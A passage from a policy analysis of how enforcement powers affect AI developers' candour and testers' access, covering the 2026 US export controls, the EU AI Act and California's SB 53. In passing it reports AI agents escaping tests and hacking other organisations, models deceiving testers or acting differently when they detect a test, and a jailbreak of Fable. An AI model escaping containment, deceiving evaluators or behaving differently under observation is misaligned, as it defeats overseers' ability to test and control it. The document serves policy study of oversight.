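AI developers can't copy the anonymity of the NASA system. With 10,000 reports a month, NASA can remove the pilot's name, the airline and the date and still have a useful account of a confusing instruction. CAISI has agreements with five developers. If it told four of them that "a developer" had found a model misbehaving in a certain way, they would probably guess which developer it was. CAISI's own staff would already know, because the developer would have sent them the model.

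Immunity doesn't depend on anonymity, so it could carry over to AI developers, and the use restriction in H.R. 9363 is a version of it. Pilots knew that even if the FAA wanted to break its promise of immunity, it would have trouble finding out whom to punish. An AI developer's identity would be known, so the developer would have to trust the restriction with neither that protection nor a track record like NASA's.

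Developers and institutes also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes a reputation for honesty valuable. Suppose a regulator reviews models from trusted developers two weeks faster, and this is worth £10 million per launch. A developer that plans ten launches stands to lose £100 million if officials catch it hiding something. If hiding a fault would save it £20 million, it would do better to own up whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above 20%. At a 10% chance, it would still gain by keeping quiet. Repeated dealing increases what a developer loses if caught, but it can't make up for a regulator that never catches anyone, and Boeing withheld information from the FAA despite having dealt with it for decades.

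Whether firms would tell less therefore depends a good deal on what the institutes can find without their help. Just as an EPA inspector can take a sample from a pipe, UK AISI can test a model and find that its safeguards fail or that it is good at hacking, and it has done so many times. A developer that expects the testers to find such a problem has little reason to hide it, and may gain by reporting it first. For problems of this kind, the environmental studies are probably the better guide, and enforcement powers might well lead to more disclosure.

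Other facts would be very hard for testers to discover in a few weeks. They may not learn how a model behaved during training, what it did when the company's own staff used it, or that engineers already suspect it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Like the FAA in 1975, the testers depend on people to report mistakes that nobody else saw. A power to punish could make developers less willing to disclose these things, and more test runs would do little to reveal them.

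An access power could move some facts from the second group to the first, for example by giving testers a developer's training records. The testers would then rely less on the developer's candour, but they would still need to know where to look in a very large amount of data.

Environmental law also has fairly clear rules. A factory either has a permit for its waste or it doesn't, so a company knows when it has a violation to report, and researchers can count the reports. Most of the alarming findings about AI models don't involve a broken rule. If a model deceives its testers in 2% of trials, it isn't clear in law whether that is a violation, so an amnesty for violations might not cover it. An AI version of the Audit Policy would need to reward reports of worrying results as well as violations, and to cover grave dangers, which the EPA left out.

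The pilots' scheme may fit individual engineers better than it fits their employers. An engineer at a large developer has some chance of staying anonymous among thousands of staff, but the company has none. The engineer could report a hazard to a neutral body that has no power over anyone, and that body could warn all the developers without revealing the source. Engineers would need protection from their employer as much as from the government, because they could lose their jobs and shares but have no licence for a regulator to suspend. A detailed report might still identify its author if, for example, only six people worked on the part of the model that failed.

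## Second point of dispute: what followed when Washington applied pressure in 2026

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. If developers stop cooperating with a government that uses force, signs should have appeared in the following months. The events are an imperfect test, because the pressure came from the White House and the export control office rather than from CAISI, and the officials had very few written rules to follow.

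### A voluntary order, then a compulsory one

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how compulsory it should be. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could ask whether a model under development was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

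News reports often described this as 30 days before public release. The difference matters for a model that goes first to a small group of companies, because the government would see it before those companies did, and perhaps months before the public.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This limits only what officials may create under that section. Another clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls without contradicting the order's wording.

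The order gave CAISI a small role. The three lead agencies only had to consult CAISI's parent body, NIST, and the NSA's director would decide which models were covered. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divided testing among national security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role.

The order also committed the government to protecting developers' secrets, but it left unclear whether officials could use what they learned against the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. It also noted that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

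On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used a legal power to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them.

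Anthropic had cooperated before the ban. By its account, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The company still faced a ban a few days after launch, and another developer might conclude that cooperating brings no protection. But Anthropic believed that somebody had passed the jailbreak to the government. Nothing in its statement suggests that officials used a confidential admission by its engineers against it, which is what people who worry about candour fear most.

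The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 27 June and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the models no longer required an export licence. By then Anthropic had agreed to add new filters against hacking and to expand its work with the government, according to MeriTalk. The promises were formally voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated them while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

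### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

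OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Altman wrote in his memo that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". In public, the company argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. It accepted the limits for the short term because it thought they were the quickest way to a wide release.

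The procedure seems to have been quite informal. OpenAI executives told WIRED that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, and that the voluntary framework did not yet exist (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

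OpenAI could legally have refused. But the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to think the department could do it again.

Later in July, CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve which organisations received each company's most capable hacking models. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin recounts that, according to CNBC's source, approval would now go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government "provide[s] approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary. The evidence for a government veto over partners therefore comes from press sources, whereas both sides acknowledged the export controls.

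### The August framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August and met the large developers at the White House on 4 August. The framework covers only "closed" models, which developers keep on their own servers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it expressly excludes open models once developers have released them. A company can submit a closed model for government review under agreed security terms.

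The exemption for open models spares Meta and Nvidia a review of theirs, and also leaves out Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose makers were unlikely to volunteer. The heaviest scrutiny therefore falls on the companies that already cooperated most. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as saying that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of firms.

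The White House has kept the text secret. Only the participating companies know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

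At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, prevent models from hacking other systems, bring in independent assessors, and have a committee of board members review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

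Congress did not make any of this compulsory. Opponents blocked a Senate bill for mandatory safety reviews, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. In October Washington demanded incident reports from developers, although Congress had not created a general duty to report AI incidents. Such reports depend on candour much more than early access does.

The accord gained deadlines in early December, when each of the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, set up an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board committee review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to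 finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet seen a model.

The accord is only weak evidence about cooperation with the institutes. Its published commitments concern auditors, boards and internal controls, but do not include giving CAISI a model. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five companies known to have such agreements.

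### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He set out the argument at length in August, in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government was in effect deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early, and when the public could have it. He says the export controls on Anthropic then served as an "implicit threat" to every other developer. In October, Conner (2026) applied the same label to the secret framework in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. He asks which models are covered, who can read the rules, and whether they stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

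Commentators with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Soon after the order, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* said more mildly that developers might find it hard to refuse, because refusing could harm their reputation and bring scrutiny on national security grounds.

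The label fits the launch of GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI had a finished product, wanted to sell it to everyone, and waited until officials agreed. It fits Fable less well, because Anthropic launched that model without a licence and the government intervened afterwards, which is closer to a product recall. Since August it has been very hard to tell whether the label fits, because outsiders don't know whether a developer that skipped the review could launch a closed model without trouble.

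Even where this system can be called licensing, it was an unusual form, with none of the statutory deadlines that bind the FDA. OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials were judging its customers, and the government gave Anthropic no written reasons. If developers reacted badly, they might be objecting to the arbitrariness rather than to needing approval, but if they tolerated even this system, they would probably tolerate a fairer one.

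### Did developers share less?

No developer is publicly known to have stopped sharing models with the American government because of the pressure, and the available evidence suggests access grew. According to GovConWire, Anthropic's promises in June included giving government testers more access before release, with support from its technical staff. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to put resources into joint research. In September, when Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1, comparable American organisations reportedly received the model before launch. This is some evidence that Anthropic kept its word to Washington.

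OpenAI's behavior changed less, because the company was already cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI began previewing the model with the government about a month before the limited launch, and before the ban on Anthropic's models. The ban therefore cannot have caused that early access, but it may well have influenced OpenAI's later decision to let officials shape the launch.

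A month's preview compares well with the "limited period" the institutes had with o1 in 2024. But the "previewing" included meetings between Altman and the White House, and a briefing on what a model can do is much less useful to testers than the model itself. There seems to be no public record of when American testers first got to use GPT-5.6, or whether they had a version without safeguards.

It is even less clear whether CAISI's own access grew or shrank. Developers had accepted renegotiated agreements with the centre in May, before the pressure began. The June order then put other agencies in charge of testing models' hacking abilities, and by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A developer might have given the NSA more access and CAISI less, so that the government as a whole still appeared to gain. A count of CAISI's evaluations since June, with dates of access and release,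 would answer much of this question.

After June, Britain suffered the clearest loss of access when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. That pressure made developers cooperate more with Washington and less with Britain. Asking only whether force drives developers away from the government that uses it would miss this effect.

#### What nobody outside can see

A developer could deliver every model on time and still tell the testers less. CAISI's staff might notice engineers becoming slower to mention odd results, or lawyers starting to join the calls. Nobody has published such observations, so there is no direct evidence on whether developers became more or less candid.

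OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly admitted serious faults within weeks of the government's intervention. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped from a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. About a week later it said that three more companies had been targets, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. These admissions are weaker evidence of candour than they look, however. A company that is attacked may find out, so OpenAI could not count on keeping the attacks secret.

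Duball summarises a less encouraging report in The New York Times, based on internal emails. OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company had not acted on them. This doesn't show that pressure made OpenAI less candid, because most of the events probably came before the pressure and it isn't known whether OpenAI had told CAISI. But the staff's concerns are an example of the kind of information that testers may never receive.

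The power to withdraw a model after launch could even make developers more open about some faults. In the earlier example, a company that told the institute about a failing safeguard expected to lose £17 million overall, mainly because officials might delay the launch. Suppose officials can also switch the model off after launch, which would cost the company £300 million, and there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds and reports the fault. Keeping quiet then costs £30 million on average, so the company does better to tell the institute. If the chance is only 2%, keeping quiet costs £6 million on average and the company says nothing. The two choices cost the same when that chance is a little under 6%.

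Outsiders can easily find jailbreaks, since anyone with an account can look for one. After June, a sensible developer would probably want to tell the government about them before outsiders do. Anthropic's promise of fast notification is consistent with that.

### Why developers kept cooperating

Fear of further orders explains why companies let the government delay their launches much better than it explains why they shared their models. OpenAI accepted limits it disliked two weeks after the government had shut down its rival's best models, and a source told Axios that the August framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". But OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the shutdown, and Anthropic had let officials attack Fable's safeguards before launch.

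Government contracts may also have played a part. Anthropic had been in dispute with the Defense Department since February over the terms on which the military could use its models, and the administration was trying in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic in that dispute. On 5 June Trump also told the national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff, which gave developers plenty of government business to compete for. Still, Anthropic promised more access while it was in dispute with the government's largest department. No public document makes a contract depend on early access to a model, so the evidence for this explanation remains circumstantial.

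The companies stressed a quick release. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was the "strongest path to broader availability", and Anthropic was trying to get two models back on sale. This motive overlaps with fear, since a company only needs the government's help to release a model quickly if the government can slow it down. But the two motives lead to different predictions, because a developer that cooperates for speed will stop once reviews take more time than they save. OpenAI tolerated a 12-day review, but it might not tolerate a six-month one, especially while Chinese developers release open models that need no review.

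Developers and officials were also worried about hacking. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos from the public in April, before the order existed, and the attacks in July gave both groups a reason to want better tests. This shared concern explains the early cooperation well, and it probably made the September accord easier to sign. It explains less well why OpenAI would let officials vet its customers one by one after the company's own assessment had found that GPT-5.6 was below its "critical" level for cyber risk.

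The most likely explanation is that developers shared models mainly because they wanted help with a danger they recognised, and accepted limits on release mainly because they feared something worse or wanted to launch soon. Evidence of how developers handled models with no unusual hacking ability would help to separate these motives. If they also submitted those models early, shared concern about hacking could not be the reason.

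### What this implies for an institute with legal powers

In 2026, the government took a company's most important products off the market without publishing its reasons, and the company responded by promising more access. This is evidence against the strongest prediction about enforcement, that developers will stop cooperating with a government that uses force. But six months is a short time, and the result applies only partly to an institute with its own powers.

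CAISI did not issue the export controls, and nobody has suggested that its testers asked for them, so an engineer could still see the centre as a place to get help. But CAISI and the export control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department under Lutnick, who signed the letter lifting the controls. If developers could not tolerate a tester with close ties to an enforcer, this arrangement should have caused visible trouble, but none appeared. That gives modest support to keeping testing and enforcement in separate bodies, and suggests that the barrier between them need not be very high for developers to keep giving testers access. There is no evidence either way on whether such a low barrier affects how candid developers are.

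A statutory power would differ from the pressure of 2026 in ways that developers say they want. When Anthropic protested the ban, it repeated that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent process set by statute. OpenAI has similarly called for a stronger CAISI, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the company's proposal would also override state laws, so OpenAI would get something valuable in return. Companies can support a law in general and still resist its details, but it would be odd for firms to make these statements if they planned to stop talking to any tester with legal powers.

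The American government also has leverage over these companies that few others could match. It can stop their exports, it buys their products, and they could not easily move their staff and data centres out of its reach, so a developer that was angry with Washington in June had very few options. Developers could respond to British pressure by launching late in Britain or giving UK AISI only what the law required. The lack of any visible withdrawal from American testing therefore gives Parliament rather little evidence of how the same companies would respond to a British power.

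## Third point of dispute: do legal powers secure access?

The European Union and California have both passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law clearly gives officials a right to test every new model before release. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and take it off the market. Yet European officials got access to Anthropic's most closely guarded models later than UK AISI, which has no legal powers. Most of that delay came before the Commission's powers began, so it is weak evidence that powers deter cooperation.

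### What the Commission can do, step by step

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can start by requesting the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and specify the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending the request, the Commission's AI Office may hold informal talks with the developer, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue".

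If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate the model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after its scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

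*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how deep this access can go. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Testers may get the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. UK AISI has to negotiate for testing without such logging, and developers refused to hand over weights when British officials asked in 2023. On paper, European testers could get much deeper access to a model than British ones can.

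Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, after a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law. This is close to an approval power, but a developer can launch without permission unless the Commission steps in.

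Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a required measure. Article 101 has no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

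#### What the fines do to candour

Setting the same maximum fine for a breach and for lying about it may do little to encourage honesty. Suppose a developer has broken a rule and the Commission asks about it. If the developer answers honestly, it will be fined €200 million. A lie may avoid the fine, but if the Commission discovers it, the developer will owe €400 million, half for the breach and half for the lie. If the chance of discovery is 30%, lying costs €120 million on average, and honesty becomes cheaper only when the chance is above 50%.

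Reducing fines for developers that admit violations, as American environmental regulators do, would help. If the Commission halved the fine for an honest answer, honesty would be cheaper than concealment whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments a developer has made, but it does not mention prompt disclosure. The Commission could perhaps still offer a reduction, since its fines must be proportionate.

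Documents that a developer volunteers can also become part of a case. The implementing regulation protects trade secrets, but it treats a company that volunteers documents as agreeing that the Commission may show them, under strict terms, to the outside lawyers and experts of an accused company.

#### The gap before release

The Act may not cover a model before its release, when the institutes most want to see it. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model in its last month before launch fits that description fairly well, so a developer could argue that the AI Office has no right to see it yet. The Commission might reply that a finished model awaiting its launch date is no longer in development, and no court has settled the point.

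The AI Office also needs a reason to evaluate a model, such as inadequate documents or a suspected systemic risk, and must first consult a board of the member states. The Act therefore gives the Commission a strong power over models already on sale but a doubtful one over unreleased models, which UK AISI and CAISI test with developers' consent.

### What the Commission has used so far

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has used only its power to request information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the first requests by early September. They went to selected developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue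 with them. This gives developers a reason to talk to the Commission before it sends them a request.

The Commission has given particular attention to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. Five days later Virkkunen said in a speech that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

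OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Both companies replied.

This is the clearest European case of officials using a power after voluntary cooperation had fallen short. Its effect is less clear, because outsiders don't know whether the replies were fuller than the first documents. The companies may also have volunteered so little because they feared a fine, in which case the powers would have helped cause the problem. But UK AISI can't fine anyone, and developers have kept the training of their best models from it too, so fear of punishment is not the only reason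 companies withhold information.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model under Article 92, required a measure or imposed a fine.

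The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

The outcome could affect how open other developers are about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs themselves in July, days before the powers took effect. If the Commission fines them, another developer whose agent escapes unnoticed may decide to say nothing. Disclosure will look much less risky if the Commission instead closes the cases in return for binding promises of better containment.

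Developers may have to wait a long time to find out how the AI Act will be enforced. Christoph compares it with the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against X, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and a developer could release several models in that time.

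### How ENISA got Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Anthropic's model after about four months of talks. Anthropic announced the first Mythos in April 2026 and let UK AISI test it, but had not agreed to give the EU access by 11 May. That day the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and asked Anthropic for something similar, as Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported. The Commission did not yet know whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive OpenAI's model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* observed that European regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access.

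After Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, the Commission also made a threat. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and soon offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The EU could not accept immediately because it first had to set up a secure way to use the model (Digital Watch, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The two sides also had to agree terms (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). From 12 June, the American export controls cut off foreign users of the newer Mythos 5 for 18 days.

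On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). OpenAI had already given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also granted it access to GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

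British access over the same months was earlier for at least two of the four models:

| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos (April) | Published results six days after the announcement | No confirmed access |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Testing by 25 July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September) | Tested before release | Access by 10 September |

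It isn't known whether ENISA received GPT-6 Astra before or after its release.

### Why Europe waited longer than Britain

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect. If fear of the Act had kept Anthropic away, the company should have become more reluctant once the powers were in force. Anthropic had known for two years that the powers were coming, so the prospect of them could have slowed the talks in the spring. But OpenAI knew this too, and it volunteered a model in May.

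The powers may even have helped. Anthropic offered access soon after the Commission's threat, and a company that expects an order in August has a reason to negotiate its own terms in June. But the timing would also fit if Anthropic had needed time to decide which foreign governments to trust with a dangerous model.

The export controls explain only part of the delay. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, so the controls can't have been the obstacle for the nearly seven weeks after that. More likely, the EU needed time to build a secure system and agree terms. UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024 and already had the people, equipment and procedures.

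The two agencies also do different work. ENISA helps protect European networks, and it can learn a good deal about the threat to them by studying a model already in use. ENISA may not have been seeking a pre-release test, so it would be unfair to count every day after release as a failure of European access.

Anthropic gave its model to ENISA, a technical agency, while the Commission kept the powers over general-purpose models, including the power to fine. Some people want a similar separation of testing from enforcement in Britain, but the resemblance is limited because the Commission negotiated ENISA's access and would presumably hear about anything alarming.

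Four models from two companies are far too few to measure how much powers deter or encourage access, but they count against the two most confident predictions. Developers kept dealing with European officials after the powers began, yet those officials still didn't get Mythos 5.1. UK AISI didn't get that model either, so the European officials' lack of access is weak evidence about European law. Anthropic had released the model only to American organisations and could have argued that it was not on the European market.

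#### Has the AI Office tested an unreleased model?

There is no public record of the AI Office testing any model before release, although it can run tests. In July 2025, it and two other members of an international network of AI institutes ran the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But in public it has acted mainly as a regulator that reads documents.

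Staffing may be part of the reason. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 people worked in the office's AI safety unit in June 2026, most of them with technical backgrounds. UK AISI has more than twice as many technical specialists. The European Commission announced in July that it would pay for more evaluation capacity to support the AI Office, but it doesn't expect this to start until 2027.

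Outside experts could fill the gap, though Christoph says few people are qualified to test frontier models. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but it may count against the testers who know the models best.

### The EU code of practice

The EU code of practice shows how developers respond to a voluntary arrangement within a binding law. The Act's duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office prepared the code with developers and others, and developers can use it as a guide to meeting those duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, as Christoph recounts. Meta is the most prominent developer that did not sign it.

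A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, and that other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. The Commission also has to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

This is some evidence that developers may keep volunteering after a law has passed. Most of the leading companies signed even though signing could no longer prevent the law, probably because they expected easier supervision in return. A British law could offer a similar bargain. For example, a developer that gave UK AISI regular early access might face fewer formal demands from a separate regulator.

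However, signing a code is much easier than handing over an unreleased model or admitting a fault, and the companies signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone. The benefits of signing are also hard to see so far. The two companies that may soon face formal investigations, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. Their incidents were serious enough to explain this, but if Meta received less attention in the meantime, other developers would wonder what signing had gained them. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the Commission has not published a list of the companies it has questioned.

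Despite Meta's refusal, binding law lets the Commission send it a request for information under Article 91 and fine it for a misleading answer, whereas UK AISI can only ask for information.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is milder than the AI Act. It requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage serious risks, but gives the state no right to test their models.

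*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study by a large group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

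The study recommends that California strengthen the system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that both disclosure and checking need work. It also leaves open how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be, which matters because a company can publish a vague framework that reveals very little. But a recommendation to improve reporting does not prove that developers hid incidents, so the first year gives only weak evidence about how fully they disclose.

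Some of the people behind the study have since joined organisations with an interest in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Another writer moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. They finished their work on the study before moving, so their moves justify reading it with some care but not dismissing it.

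SB 53, which makes developers publish documents and report incidents, does offer some evidence that mild duties don't damage voluntary testing. In the year after it passed, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers and UK AISI had its best access so far. This is unsurprising, since neither institute enforces the Californian law and a report to the state does not in itself delay a launch.

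Checking the reports is the harder problem. California could learn a great deal from CAISI, which tests many of the same models, but the use restriction in H.R. 9363, the federal bill on CAISI, would also bind the states. The restriction would protect companies' candour with CAISI, but it would make it harder for California to discover that a company had told the state less than it told CAISI. New York and Illinois, which have similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, would have the same difficulty.
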